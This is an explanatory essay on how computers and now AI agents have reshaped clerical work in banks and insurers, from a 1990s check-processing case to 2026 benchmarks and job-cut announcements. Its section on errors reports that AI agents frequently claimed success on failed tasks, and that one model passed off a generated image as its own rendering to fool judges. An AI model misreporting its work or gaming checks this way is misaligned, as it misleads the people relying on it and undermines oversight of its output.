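Upstairs, the exceptions department handled the roughly 3 percent of checks that needed individual attention, such as those with a doubtful signature, a stop-payment order or too little money in the account. Before 1994 its jobs were narrow in the way Braverman described, although no modern computer system had created them. One group of clerks compared signatures, another dealt with stopped checks and a third with overdrafts. Workers searched boxes for the right piece of paper, and a doubtful check could pass through three or four levels before anyone decided whether to pay it. One manager said that people "checked their brains at the door." Most of the clerks were women with a high school education, and 30 percent left each year.

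The division of labor caused mistakes. Suppose a customer who was short of money wrote a $3,000 check and then asked the bank to stop it. The check might go to one clerk as a stopped payment, to another as an overdraft and to a third to verify the signature, because it was for more than $2,000. None of the three could see the whole situation, so the bank might mistakenly charge the customer both a stop-payment fee and an overdraft fee. If he complained at his branch, the branch had no single person upstairs to call.

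The vice president in charge wanted "fewer people doing more work in more interesting jobs." Managers asked groups of clerks what annoyed them, and the clerks wanted to divide the work by customer instead of by type of problem. The bank agreed. It gave each clerk 80 hours of training and a block of accounts, and she handled every exception on those accounts.

The department had 650 clerks handling 65,000 exceptions a day. Reorganizing the jobs reduced the number it needed to 530, and the imaging system, installed later, reduced it to 470. So two-thirds of the reduction came from the reorganization and a third from the new technology. High turnover again made layoffs unnecessary, but 180 positions disappeared, nearly all of them held by high school graduates.

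Average pay upstairs rose 27 percent after inflation, from $10.64 an hour to $13.50. This probably overstates the increase, because the first figure covers only the 80 percent of staff in lower-level positions, while the second covers the whole department. If the other 20 percent had averaged $15 an hour, the true increase would have been about 17 percent, still much larger than the increase downstairs.

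Managers now asked applicants for the new jobs to describe problems they had solved at school or work, and several supervisors had to approve each applicant. This process favored college graduates, whom the department had not recruited before. Existing clerks could learn to use the computers fairly easily, but managers found it harder to teach them to see how one exception might lead to another. Some workers felt overwhelmed even after the training, according to The American Prospect.

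### Why did one technology have two results?

On both floors, computers took over tasks that a programmer could describe as a series of rules, such as reading a clear number or delivering a document. People kept the other tasks, and managers had to decide how to combine them.

Much of the difference comes from how hard it was to pass work from one person to another. While every check existed only on paper, it made sense for one operator downstairs to do everything to it, even though that meant a highly paid balancer spent time removing staples. Once a picture of the check could appear on any screen, handing it over took almost no effort. The bank could then gain from specialization, since a keyer can read the amount without knowing who wrote the check.

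Upstairs, the tasks depended on one another. A clerk who has just processed a customer's stop-payment order already knows why the next overdraft notice on the same account may be wrong. If a different clerk handles the notice, that clerk has to find this out again or make a mistake. Imaging made it easier for one person to see everything about an account, which favored broader jobs. Customer service also mattered more upstairs, since each exception could become a complaint.

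Managers had less freedom downstairs. Regulations required the bank to return paper checks quickly to the banks that had issued them, so the department had to keep physical handling jobs it might otherwise have eliminated. It adopted a standard set of jobs from the company that sold the equipment. Levy told The American Prospect that the nature of the work mostly determines which tasks computers take over. William Serrin, who wrote the article, doubted that managers could have made the downstairs jobs more skilled.

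Upstairs, though, managers clearly had a choice. According to a manager at Cabot, some other banks that adopted imaging kept separate jobs for signatures, overdrafts and stopped checks. Most of Cabot's savings came before the cameras arrived, so the bank could have reorganized in the 1980s. Managers said they had been too busy absorbing the banks they had bought. The prospect of new technology prompted them to rethink the work. Computers may often change jobs this way, even when the change doesn't strictly require them.

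Competition limits this kind of choice. Murnane argued that a company can keep offering better jobs only if they also improve its productivity. They did at Cabot, where the exceptions department's hourly wage bill (staff multiplied by average pay) fell from about $6,900 before the change to $6,350 afterward. The bank paid each clerk more but spent at least 8 percent less on wages for the same work. We can't yet tell from this one case whether the broader jobs would prevail everywhere, and Autor and colleagues thought too little time had passed to know.

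### Counting keystrokes

Employers measured clerks' output long before computers, for example with counters on typewriters in the early twentieth century. These took effort to read and record, and they didn't show what a clerk was doing at a particular time. A data-entry terminal could record every keystroke, pause and correction almost effortlessly, and supervisors could use the data to compare clerks each day or set quotas. Monitoring was easiest where the work consisted of many identical items, such as claims or checks, so it fell mainly on the clerks with the most repetitive jobs.

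In 1986, the National Research Council panel on technology and women's employment reviewed surveys of office workers. Most workers liked the new equipment, often because it had ended tedious work such as retyping a whole manuscript to correct a few lines. But those who reported strict quotas or close monitoring were more likely to have psychological and physical symptoms of stress.

The surveys don't show that monitoring caused the symptoms. Clerks with quotas usually also have dull, fast-paced jobs, and someone who feels stressed may be more likely to describe her supervisor as strict. In a 1995 experiment, John Aiello and Kathryn Kolb avoided these problems by giving students the same data-entry task and monitoring only some of them by computer. The monitored students reported more stress. Fast workers produced more when monitored, but slow workers produced less. Working in a close-knit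 group reduced the stress. A short laboratory experiment can't show the effects of years of monitoring, but this one suggests that dull work alone doesn't explain the symptoms.

The effect of monitoring on mistakes depends on what the employer measures. Suppose one keyer enters 3,600 checks an hour and gets one in 1,000 wrong, while another enters 4,000 and gets one in 200 wrong. The faster keyer makes about 16 more errors an hour. If each error takes five minutes to find and correct, her colleagues spend over 80 extra minutes fixing them, while her extra 400 checks save less than seven. A quota based on speed alone would still reward her over the slower keyer. Cabot Bank avoided this by basing its bonus on accuracy as well as speed, and the computer made the bonus easier to calculate. The best keyers there earned more because of monitoring, but it also made it possible to pay slower ones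 less.

### Which claims hold for which years?

Braverman's account fits data preparation from the 1950s to the 1970s fairly well. Keypunch and verifier operators were the largest group in insurers' computer departments in 1963. Their jobs were narrow and repetitive, and their output was easy to count. Programmers and analysts, mostly men, planned the work that the operators, mostly women, carried out. But these departments employed only a small share of insurers' office staff, so this is weak evidence about clerks in general.

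His account also leaves out that dividing the work into simple steps made it easy to automate, which employers usually went on to do. Scanners and terminals began to replace keypunching within about ten years, so a clerk's job could become less skilled in the 1960s and disappear in the 1970s. This was bad for the people who held those jobs, but it didn't leave the office full of deskilled clerks.

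For the terminal era, critics of the deskilling thesis have the stronger case, at least on the content of jobs. Baran's insurance clerks and the exceptions clerks at Cabot both had broader work than their predecessors. More recently, Dillender and Forsythe's *Computerization of White Collar Jobs* (2022) also found that new technology made office support jobs more skilled, and that it raised office workers' pay relative to other workers. However, the gains in employment went mainly to women with college degrees, and wages elsewhere fell. As at Cabot, the jobs improved more than the prospects of the people who used to do them.

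The answer varied between offices, even within the same industry and period. Appelbaum and Albin's *Computer Rationalization and the Transformation of Work* (1989) compared four cases in insurance. Some companies used computers to divide the work further and control it more closely, others used them to combine tasks and let clerks make more decisions, and some mixed the two approaches. Mary Murphree found that the effect of new equipment on secretaries depended largely on how many bosses each one served. The National Research Council panel could not decide whether computers had made clerical work better or worse on balance.

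Managers probably had the most choice where tasks overlapped and customers noticed the result, as with claims, overdrafts and insurance applications. In that work, the same system could support either a narrow job or a broad one, and the broad one could be cheaper. Managers had much less choice about keying amounts or removing staples, because combining those tasks gained them little. The main decisions there were how closely to measure people and what to pay them until a machine could take over.

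## What is AI doing to office work so far?

By late 2026 the best AI agents could finish about half of a set of deliberately difficult office tasks, up from a tenth in April. Banks have announced thousands of job cuts that they attribute partly to AI, but most of the cuts haven't happened yet, and some are ordinary cost cutting. Researchers have found effects on the hiring of young people and on call centers, but no large fall in overall office employment.

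### Freelance projects

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. One of the best-known measures of how well agents do paid work is the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, developed with the data company Scale. Agents receive real freelance projects, and human judges compare each result with the one a paid professional delivered. An agent passes a project if its work is at least as good.

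When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5 percent of projects. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. A stronger version released that November scored 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21 percent.

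Few of these projects resemble clerical work. They include ring designs, floor plans, animated advertisements and some data analysis. Agents did no worse on projects that had taken professionals many hours than on quick ones, so it's also hard to guess from these results how an agent would do on a clerk's short tasks.

The index uses human judges because AI judges passed too much work. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge that passed 17.9 percent of the work by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human judges passed 6.25 percent. On one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking picture from an image generator instead of a rendering of its own crude 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the model. An office that uses one AI system to check another could have the same problem.

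### Office tasks

Zapier, whose software connects business applications, has built a test much closer to clerical work. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) covers tasks in six business functions, including finance, operations and customer support. An AI agent works in simulated versions of 47 programs, such as email, spreadsheets and customer databases.

In one task, an online meeting clashes with a calendar event at 2 p.m. The agent has to find both, look up the company's priority policy in a spreadsheet and check the inbox for messages that override it. It must then mark the event that has to move as rescheduled and post a note to colleagues with the ID numbers of both. A program checks the records, and the agent fails if any is wrong or if it emailed someone it shouldn't have.

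The best score on Zapier's test in April 2026 was 9.9 percent. In the results Anthropic published in November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 51.4 percent. Zapier sometimes revises the test, so the scores may not be exactly comparable, but revisions are unlikely to explain a fivefold rise.

Agents did better in some functions than in others. The table gives the best score in each, from Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*.

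| Function | Best score |
|---|---|
| Operations | 68% |
| Marketing | 68% |
| Finance | 65% |
| Sales | 59% |
| Customer support | 46% |
| Human resources | 43% |

Each function has only a little over 100 scored tasks, so a gap of a few points means little, but the gap between operations and human resources is large enough to be real.

These scores probably understate how much ordinary office work agents can do. Zapier started from workflows that its customers found hard to automate, then made them harder by adding irrelevant data and misleading records. On a separate set of simple tasks with explicit instructions, even a small, cheap model scored 97 percent in April.

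### Errors that look like finished work

Agents that failed often reported success. In April, Anthropic's best model did this in 72 percent of its failures, OpenAI's in 84 percent and Google's in 91 percent. Some agents processed only part of a list of 12 emails, then summarized the job as if they had done them all. Others couldn't find a record in the customer database and never tried the spreadsheet where it was.

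Suppose an office gives an agent 100 tasks, and it completes 54 and fails 46. If it reports 80 percent of the failures as successes, the office receives 91 tasks marked as finished, of which about 37 are wrong. Someone has to check all 91. Newer models may report their failures more accurately, but an office would need to know how often they still report false successes before it stopped checking.

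Whether the agent saves money depends on the cost of checking as well as the success rate. Let *L* be the cost of having a clerk do the task, *a* the cost of running the agent, *c* the cost of checking its work, and *s* the share of tasks it gets right. If a clerk redoes the failures, the office saves money when

*a* + *c* + (1 − *s*)*L* < *L*, or *s* > (*a* + *c*) ÷ *L*.

Anthropic's best model cost $1.80 per task in April. If a clerk costs $30 an hour and needs ten minutes for the task, the labor cost *L* is $5. If checking the agent's work takes three minutes, the checking cost *c* is $1.50. To break even, the agent has to get at least 66 percent of the tasks right, so a 54 percent success rate would lose money. Halving the checking time would lower the threshold to 51 percent. A small improvement in accuracy or in checking can turn an unprofitable use of AI into a profitable one.

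Agents get most individual steps right. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, scores the Zapier tasks differently, by the share of objectives a model completes without breaking any of the rules it was given. In July, the best model scored 48.6 percent (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By late 2026, the top score in Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* was 79.3 percent. If the score ignored rule-breaking, the leading models would reach about 94 percent.

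This helps explain why the same models finish far fewer whole tasks. If a task has ten objectives and an agent has an independent 94 percent chance of completing each, it completes all ten only 54 percent of the time. This is only an illustration, because real errors aren't independent and tasks vary in length.

### Insurance claims

The same arithmetic fits a test of insurance claims well. *InsClaimBench* (2026), by researchers at Fudan and Nanjing universities, tested six AI models on 3,780 car, property and health claims that an AI model had written from real insurance rules. Each of the six judged whether individual rules applied, decided whether the insurer should pay, and calculated the amount.

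The best model got about 95.5 percent of the individual rules right. A claim involved about 23 rules on average, so if errors were independent, the model would get every rule right in about 35 percent of claims. It did so in 37 percent. Since some mistakes don't affect the outcome, the models did better at deciding whether to pay, getting that right in 74 to 80 percent of claims. They got both the decision and the amount right in 48 to 73 percent.

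Four claims experts reviewed about a tenth of the claims and made the right payment decision 97 percent of the time. The six models were older or cheaper than the best available in late 2026, so the gap has probably narrowed. But the test also left out some of a claims clerk's difficulties, because the models received complete files as text and nobody had to phone a claimant for a missing document.

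Agents had a similar weakness in hospital paperwork. *HealthAdminBench*, an April 2026 test, found that they showed promise on parts of administrative tasks but were unreliable at completing whole tasks.

### What banks and insurers have announced

The table lists some of the largest plans that banks and insurers have linked to AI.

| Company | Planned cut | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Barclays | About 5,000 jobs, or 5% of staff | 2026 program, with 1,000 gone by midyear |
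| Standard Chartered | More than 7,000 corporate function jobs | By 2030 |
| JPMorgan, consumer banking operations | About 10% of staff | Over about five years from 2025 |
| Allianz, travel insurance business | Up to 1,800 jobs, mostly in call centers | Over 12 to 18 months from late 2025 |

Barclays announced job cuts on October 22, 2026. About 60 percent of its restructuring concerns support functions, according to *Barclays calls AI 'icing on the cake' as it culls jobs* (Mawson, 2026). The only example that the finance director, Anna Cross, gave of AI's effect on these functions was that the bank needed fewer software developers. She also said that call center volumes had fallen by 10 percent in a year, which she credited to better customer-facing technology without naming AI, and that branches had about 10 percent fewer employees each.

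The call center figure matters most for clerks, since fewer calls mean less work whatever the cause. Cross added that technology had made call center staff more productive. If each worker handled 5 percent more calls, a 10 percent fall in volume would cut the hours needed by about 14 percent (0.90 ÷ 1.05 = 0.86). The lower branch staffing has less to do with AI, because banks have been cutting tellers since about 2010, as customers started banking on their phones.

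The chief executive, C. S. Venkatakrishnan, called AI "the icing on the cake, not the cake," the cake being standardized data, modern systems and simpler processes. Sharon Graham, leader of the union Unite, accused the bank of using AI as an excuse to discard staff (Cameron, 2026, *AI is coming for bankers*). Carsten Maple, a professor at the University of Warwick, thought it a mistake to attribute all 5,000 cuts to AI, but he took them as a sign that AI investment was starting to affect employment in banking.

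Standard Chartered had about 51,000 people in support services in June 2025 and plans to cut more than 15 percent of its corporate function jobs by 2030, according to Li's (2026) *StanChart targets higher return, to reduce more than 7,000 roles by 2030*. If the 15 percent applies to all 51,000, the cut is about 3.5 percent a year. Staff in the clerical units in Weinberg's study left voluntarily at nearly three times that rate, so the bank may be able to avoid most layoffs by not replacing people who leave. The bank's media release, summarized in Human Resources Online's *Standard Chartered plans 15% cut to corporate functions roles*, lists AI alongside ordinary automation and data analysis.

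The chief executive, Bill Winters, caused an outcry when he said the bank was replacing "in some cases, lower-value human capital," and later apologized for upsetting colleagues. The head of another large bank, however, insisted over lunch that AI was having no material effect on jobs, according to *From mild to wild* (Norman, 2026).

JPMorgan made its forecast in May 2025, before the recent gains in the tests above. Marianne Lake, who then ran its consumer bank, called the 10 percent figure conservative and said she would bet on a larger cut (Toulon 2026, *AI's impact on operations has been brutally efficient*). The Allianz plan is less certain than the others because it comes from a November 2025 Reuters report that relied on an unnamed source.

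### What banks have already done

Six large American banks, including JPMorgan, Citi and Bank of America, had together shed about 15,000 employees by April 2026, according to a New York Times report that Toulon cites. All six credited AI to some degree. In the first quarter they made $47 billion in profit, 18 percent more than a year earlier, so falling business doesn't explain the cuts. The jobs ranged from the back office to the front office, and it's unclear how many were clerical.

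Citi's cuts fell heavily on San Antonio, Tucson and Tampa. Banks had moved standardized work, such as signing up new clients, to cheaper cities like these, and AI agents do this kind of work best.

BNY, a bank that holds and transfers securities for other institutions, has gone further in giving clerical tasks to AI. It uses AI agents, which it calls digital employees, with their own names, roles and access rights. Among other tasks, they check that the names and destinations in payment instructions are correct before the money moves. The bank's data chief, Sarthak Pattanaik, described the human operator's new job as training these agents. BNY's example shows which tasks a bank will now hand over, but not how many people the bank needs as a result.

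Banks are making much of the reduction by leaving jobs unfilled, which layoff counts rarely capture. JPMorgan told its managers to "resist headcount growth where possible," and by July 2026 banks were freezing hiring in some areas as they deployed more AI, according to *AI is starting to replace humans in operations, analyst jobs* (Crosman, 2026).

AI is also affecting jobs well above the clerical level. Cameron cites a Bloomberg report that HSBC plans to cut the number of financial advisers in its British wealth business by 70 percent, as part of a push to use AI to serve rich clients.

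### How reliable are the counts?

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, counts announced American job cuts by the reason employers give. From January to September 2026, employers cited AI for 120,136 cuts, about 21 percent of the total and more than for any other reason. In September alone, the share was 9 percent. Some of the announced cuts will take years to carry out.

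The reasons employers give for job cuts can overstate or understate the role of AI. A company that is cutting costs may prefer to present itself as a leader in AI, as Unite accused Barclays of doing. But managers may keep quiet about AI to avoid alarming their staff. Charlie Scharf, the chief executive of Wells Fargo, said in December 2025 that most of his peers were reluctant to admit how much AI would affect headcount.

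Companies have also cut fewer jobs than they expected. In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to reduce their organization's headcount over the following year. A year later, only 14 percent reported that it had, and two-thirds reported little or no change. In the 2026 survey, 39 percent expected a reduction over the next year. If these expectations are off by the same proportion, about 17 percent will see one.

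Tania Babina, a finance professor at the University of Maryland, argued in June 2026 that there was no systematic evidence that AI was taking jobs (Pizzolato, *Are fears of AI taking jobs overblown?*, 2026). Companies that use AI the most are generally also hiring more (Crosman, *The biggest AI spenders are hiring more, too*, 2026). That is weak evidence that AI creates jobs, because companies that are already growing can afford both more software and more people.

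### Employment studies

Studies of payrolls and hiring don't depend on what employers choose to announce. The largest effects researchers have found are on people at the start of their careers.

In an August 2026 paper whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of American 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. In an earlier paper on the same question, they used records from ADP, a large payroll company, to compare young workers in different occupations at the same employer. This helps rule out the possibility that the companies with many exposed jobs were simply doing badly.

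The exposed jobs in this research include software development, customer service and office administration, so the 19 percent isn't an estimate for clerks alone. Technology companies also hired an unusually large number of young people in 2021 and 2022, then cut back for reasons unrelated to AI. Comparing workers within the same company only partly corrects for this, because a company can cut back on programmers more than on other staff.

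France's central bank, the Banque de France, reported in *Generative AI* (October 2026) that French employers had reduced permanent hiring of young people more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022. It found no discernible fall in total headcount, but hiring can drop sharply before headcount visibly changes. If an occupation with 1,000 workers that normally hires 100 a year hires a fifth fewer, school leavers and new graduates have a fifth fewer openings, yet the occupation is only 2 percent smaller after a year, which is hard to detect.

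According to a November 2026 report on the news site Head Topics, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. At least part of this decline therefore probably has other causes, such as a weak economy. The Canadian result doesn't directly contradict the American one, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured the gap between exposed and less exposed jobs.

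Call centers provide the best evidence on a single kind of office work. The workforce data company Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. It found that the decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who left found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

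The timing alone can't prove that chatbots caused the decline, because companies were also moving customers to apps and websites. In the Philippines, by contrast, call center and business process companies added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to their industry association. Companies in rich countries may still be moving some calls to the Philippines while automating others.

### Who is most exposed?

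Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. It doesn't measure job loss, because demand for the work may rise in response and offset some of the labor saved.

*Generative AI and Jobs* (2025), an index by Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues for the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, ranks clerical work as the broad group of occupations most exposed to AI. The index combines ratings by workers, experts and an AI model of how far AI could automate individual tasks. The most exposed category includes about 3.3 percent of the world's workers, or 4.7 percent of women and 2.4 percent of men. The gap is wider in high-income countries, at 9.6 percent of women and 3.5 percent of men, because so many women there do office work.

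Many exposed workers could find another job fairly easily. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) estimates how well people in each occupation could cope with losing their job, based on their savings, their age, how easily their skills transfer to other work, and how many jobs are nearby. Of the 37.1 million Americans in the most exposed quarter of occupations, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-average ability to adapt. Programmers and financial analysts, for example, tend to have savings and live in cities with many employers.

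The group of most concern is an estimated 6.1 million people, or 4 percent of the workforce, who have high exposure to AI and little ability to adapt. Most do clerical and administrative work, and about 86 percent are women. Many live in smaller cities and college towns with few other office employers. The estimate describes whole occupations, so it hides a lot of variation among workers in the same job. A 28-year-old receptionist with a degree may do much better than the average receptionist, and a 60-year-old with no savings may do much worse.

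The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected a gradual decline in clerical work from 2024 to 2034. It expected employment in office and administrative support as a whole to shrink, and the number of bank tellers to fall by about 13 percent, or about 1.4 percent a year. Teller numbers fell much faster between 2010 and the early 2020s, by more than 4 percent a year. The bureau bases its projections largely on past trends and made these before agents could finish even a tenth of Zapier's tasks, so they take little account of AI's more recent abilities.

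## Which of these patterns would AI repeat, and which would it break?

Offices will probably respond to AI as they did to the first computers, by hiring fewer clerks before they lay anyone off. If the change is fast, though, they could need to cut jobs faster than clerks leave. The growth in clerical jobs is much less likely to recur. It depended on office work growing rapidly and on computers being unable to do a large share of it, and AI can already do many of the tasks that those computers couldn't. Economists disagree about how long the rest will need people.

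### Tasks without rules

Early computers could do only what a programmer could write out step by step, so correspondence, exceptions and customer contact stayed with people. Autor and Thompson connect this limit to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed in 1966 that people know more than they can put into words.

AI systems learn from examples, so nobody has to write out the steps. Autor and Thompson consider this the real break with earlier machines. They contrast it with older statistical programs, which could learn only within a fixed design. A medical program built to diagnose from ten variables could not discover that an eleventh mattered, but a current system can. An insurer with decades of letters and replies on file already has examples of work it once couldn't automate.

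In *The task is not the job* (Silicon Continent, 2026), the economist Luis Garicano argues that what matters is how cheaply a company can separate a task from the rest of a job. He calls a job a weak bundle if its tasks are easy to separate and a strong bundle if they aren't. His example of a weak bundle is recording transactions and reconciling ledgers. An accountant's job is a strong bundle because she applies tax law to a particular client, signs the audit and takes legal responsibility for it.

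Customer contact may be harder to split between AI and people than record-keeping. A call that starts as a simple question can turn into a dispute, and passing the caller back and forth between AI and a person takes time. Garicano's coauthor Yanhui Wu visited a Chinese customer service company that had used its own AI model for two years. The company still relied on people to notice what customers weren't saying outright and to keep bad conversations from ending up on social media.

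Freund and a coauthor (2025) reached a similar result by estimating how skilled workers are at different tasks and simulating the effect of AI. In the simulation, office and administrative workers who specialized in processing information left those jobs and lost pay, while those who were better at dealing with customers and coordinating colleagues stayed and earned more. This is a projection, and it depends on the estimates being right.

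The best evidence that the old pattern might repeat is that a single awkward task can last for decades. Proof machine operators were still keying the amounts on checks 25 years after ERMA, because no machine could read customers' handwriting reliably. AI agents still fail about half of Zapier's difficult office tasks, so many tasks could last in the same way. But the best score on that test rose fivefold between April and November 2026, and handwriting recognition made no comparable gain in the 1960s. Correspondence and ordinary exceptions no longer look like safe work for clerks. The cases most likely to remain involve missing information, an upset customer or a decision that somebody has to answer for, and they take up much less of the day.

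### Would cheaper office work create enough new work?

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested that if AI automated 90 percent of a job, people would do the remaining 10 percent. *The Last Ten Per Cent* (Gans, 2026) examines when that would be true. For everyone to work full time on that 10 percent, there would have to be ten times as much of it. American banks' output grew by 4.7 percent a year from 1970 to 1983, and at that rate a tenfold increase would take about 50 years.

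Lower prices could speed up the growth. Economists measure this by elasticity, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, assume an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks. At that elasticity, if AI halves the cost of a task, people buy about 41 percent more of it, and the hours it takes fall by 29 percent. The 0.5 figure comes from research on broad groups of occupations. Some estimates are above 1, which would mean that demand grows enough to keep hours from falling.

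Even if sales rose 1 percent for every 1 percent drop in price, clerks at banks and insurers would still lose work, because their pay is only part of the price. Suppose a policy costs $1,000 a year, of which $100 pays for clerical work. If AI halves the clerical cost, the price falls to $950, and the insurer sells about 5 percent more policies but needs 47 percent fewer clerical hours. Sales might not grow even that much, since households have little use for a second policy on the same car.

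Growth is more likely in services that many people now go without because labor is too expensive. These might include help with a disputed bill, bookkeeping for a one-person business, or advice for someone with $5,000 in savings. Banks found customers like these in the 1960s, when they used spare computer time to send out bills for doctors and florists.

Those services created clerical jobs partly because somebody had to key in every new bill. An AI agent can do most of the added work too, so twice as many letters needn't require more clerks. The strongest counterargument is that better service brings in more of the difficult cases that people handle. A bank that answers every call at once may hear from customers who used to give up. But this extra work probably wouldn't offset a large rise in output per hour, since people would handle only a fraction of the extra calls.

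### How fast could offices change over?

By early 1963, about ten years after private companies first used computers, insurers with 80 percent of the industry's employees had installed one, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The big companies moved sooner. Those with a computer by about 1958 employed roughly 59 percent of the office staff in the bureau's survey.

AI hasn't obviously spread faster than that. In late 2025, three years after ChatGPT came out, 18 percent of American companies used AI, and they employed 32 percent of workers, according to Census Bureau surveys that Korinek and colleagues cite. The comparison is a little unfair because insurers bought computers unusually early, while the AI figure covers every industry.

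Insurers were slow to make full use of their first computers, and the use of AI also lags behind what it can do. Korinek and colleagues estimate that by mid-2026 AI could help with tasks that made up 14 percent of the economy's work, and that people used it for about a tenth of the instances of those tasks, or 1.4 percent of all work.

Individual offices should be able to convert to AI much faster than they did to computers. The companies Weinberg studied took almost three years and spent much of that time waiting for the machine. An AI agent works in the programs an office already has, and nobody has to punch years of files onto cards first.

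The change could also come in jumps. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) found in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that AI tends to take over neighboring steps in a process, and that workers use it less in jobs whose automatable steps are scattered. Suppose a job has five steps of five minutes each, and each handover to an AI system, including checking the result, takes three minutes. If AI can do the first, third and fifth steps, the clerk saves 15 minutes of work but spends nine on handovers, a gain of six. Once it can also do the second and fourth, one handover covers all five, and the gain is 22 minutes. An office might see little benefit for years and then a large one after a modest improvement in the technology.

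Several obstacles remain:

- **Old systems.** An agent can't settle a claim if the company's records disagree. Barclays' chief executive put standardized data and modern systems ahead of AI in explaining his bank's job cuts.
- **Errors.** Agents often report failed tasks as finished, so an office has to pay for checking.
- **Liability.** Garicano points out that nobody can sue or dismiss an AI system, and that banks and regulators want a person to hold responsible. This protects accountants and managers more than clerks, who rarely sign anything on their own authority.
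- **Regulation.** Banks needed a federal law in 2003 before they could generally replace paper checks with images, and similar rules could hold up particular tasks for years.

A reasonable guess is that a single office will take months to adopt AI instead of three years, while a whole industry will still take most of a decade. Clerks would then face a shorter, sharper change in their own office and find it hard to predict when it will come.

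### Could companies avoid layoffs again?

The condition for avoiding layoffs is the same as in Weinberg's offices. A company that hires nobody can avoid layoffs in a given year if output per hour rises by no more than (1 + *g*) ÷ (1 − *d*) − 1, where *g* is the growth in workload and *d* the share of staff who leave. If workload grows by 2 percent and 15 percent of staff leave, the limit is 1.02 ÷ 0.85 − 1, or 20 percent.

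| Share leaving each year | Rise in output per hour absorbed in one year | Same, if leavers' chances of finding a job halve | Years to absorb a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 10% | 5.5 |
| 15% | 20% | 14% | 3.8 |
| 20% | 28% | 19% | 2.9 |
| 30% | 46% | 30% | 1.8 |

The last column uses the departure rates in the first. The third column accounts for people quitting less when jobs are scarce. Between 2001 and 2019, American quit rates rose and fell about half as much, in percentage terms, as unemployed people's chances of finding work. Korinek and colleagues therefore treat 55 percent of quits as dependent on job prospects, so quits fall by about 28 percent when those prospects halve. The third column applies the same reduction to all departures, which slightly overstates the effect because people retire in bad years too.

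A departure rate for today's clerks is hard to find. In the household survey data that Korinek and colleagues use, an average of 0.84 percent of employed managers, professionals, sales staff and office workers became unemployed each month from 2010 to 2019, or about 10 percent a year. This leaves out people who retired or went straight to another employer, so 15 percent a year is a plausible figure for a typical office. Turnover can be much higher, as in Cabot Bank's exceptions department, where 30 percent left each year in the early 1990s.

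A bank where 15 percent of staff leave each year could therefore double its output per hour in about four years without dismissing anyone, provided that people kept leaving. But most clerks leave for other office jobs. Of the unemployed sales and office workers who find work, 72 percent stay in office, sales, managerial or professional occupations. If many employers in these fields stop hiring at once, each employer's hiring freeze reduces departures at the others.

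Transfers would also be harder. The companies Weinberg studied could move clerks to the many departments that hadn't yet computerized. General office AI could cut the need for people in billing, claims, personnel and customer service in the same year, which would put clerks in a position closer to that of telephone operators.

Whether employers can cut jobs through quits alone depends on the pace of the cuts as much as their size. In the most extreme of three scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, employment in that broad group falls by 21.5 percent between mid-2026 and the start of 2030. Spread evenly, that would be about 6.7 percent a year, slightly less than the 7.3 percent of workers who normally quit each year in their model. But almost all of the fall comes after 2027, when fewer workers quit because there are fewer jobs to move to. Layoffs make up the difference, and 17.9 percent of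 the group's workers are unemployed by 2030.

Clerks who keep their jobs may be less content. Gans (2026) argues in *Replaceable but Employed* that automation can reduce the value of work before it eliminates any jobs. If pay doesn't fully compensate for this, workers bear some of the loss. Some would presumably quit in a good job market, but they would be more likely to stay in a bad one.

### Openings for beginners

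AI seems most certain to repeat the cut in hiring, because the same arithmetic applies. If an office has 1,000 clerks, 150 of them leave each year, and its workload grows by 2 percent, it normally hires 170 people that year. If AI also raises output per hour by 10 percent, the office needs only 927 clerks, so it hires 77. Openings fall by more than half, although the staff shrinks by only 7 percent.

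School leavers in the 1950s could find other office jobs because clerical employment was growing by more than 3 percent a year nationally. Office employment is unlikely to grow like that as AI spreads. Other occupations may provide jobs instead, as they did for many of the young women who might have become telephone operators. In the middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues, employment outside management, professional, sales and office work grows by 4.6 percent by 2030. These jobs are in building, transport, food service and personal care, and school leavers who hoped for office work may not want them.

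Employers have a reason to keep training beginners, since they can't all hire people who gained their experience somewhere else. Autor and Thompson expect that if AI removes the lowest jobs in many occupations, other ways of learning will replace them, such as the apprenticeships, medical residencies and flight simulators that already exist. Carissa Robb, a consultant and former TD Bank executive, wants companies to combine apprenticeship with AI models (Crosman, 2026, *When AI does entry-level work, how do rookies learn the ropes?*).

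It is unclear who would pay to train new clerks. A surgeon's training is worth a great deal to both the hospital and the surgeon, so both accept a long residency. A year spent learning how an insurer handles complaints is worth much less, and the clerk can take that knowledge to a competitor. This training used to cost insurers little because beginners did filing or checking while they learned. AI might shorten the training instead. Autor and Thompson cite research by Brynjolfsson and others that found AI tools helped new customer service agents master the job sooner. But Autor and Thompson also suspect that these agents may become unnecessary, like the human partners in chess, where teams of a person and a computer beat either alone for only a short time.

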